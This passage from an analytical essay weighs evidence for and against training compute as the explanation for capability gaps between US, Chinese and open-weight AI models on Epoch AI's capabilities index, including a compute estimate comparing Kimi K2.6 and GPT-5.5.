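Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, where the largest computing budgets are. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 two days apart, and the gap between them is close to the one predicted from Epoch AI's compute figures. Among open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B used more training compute than GPT-4 and was only 71 days behind at its release, by Raschka's count. DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth as much compute as Llama and was 130 days behind.

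### The case against it

Compute is less good at predicting how the gap has changed. Between late 2021 and January 2025, the training compute of the largest models outside China grew about 1.7 times as fast each year as that of the largest Chinese models. With equal efficiency, this should have widened the ECI gap by 2 to 2.6 points a year. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models haven't fallen much further behind and describes the lag of open models as roughly constant. Either the developers that are behind have become relatively more efficient, or the trend in the largest models doesn't describe the most capable ones. But Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

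A company's total resources predict its models' capability even less well. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and has access to far more chips than Moonshot, but its best open-weight model is about three months behind Moonshot's. Having many chips improves a model only if the company uses them to train it and has a good training method.

The recent pairs are harder to reconcile with equal efficiency. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the ECI, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scores 158.2. If compute alone explained this gap, GPT-5.5 would have used only 3.6 to 5.4 times as much compute as Kimi K2.6. Given the earlier estimate of 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi, that is 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and little more than OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier. It is possible that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with so little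 compute, but it seems unlikely. If an estimate based on chips and training time were well above this range, it would be good evidence that Moonshot gets more capability from its training compute than OpenAI does, at least on the tests in the index.
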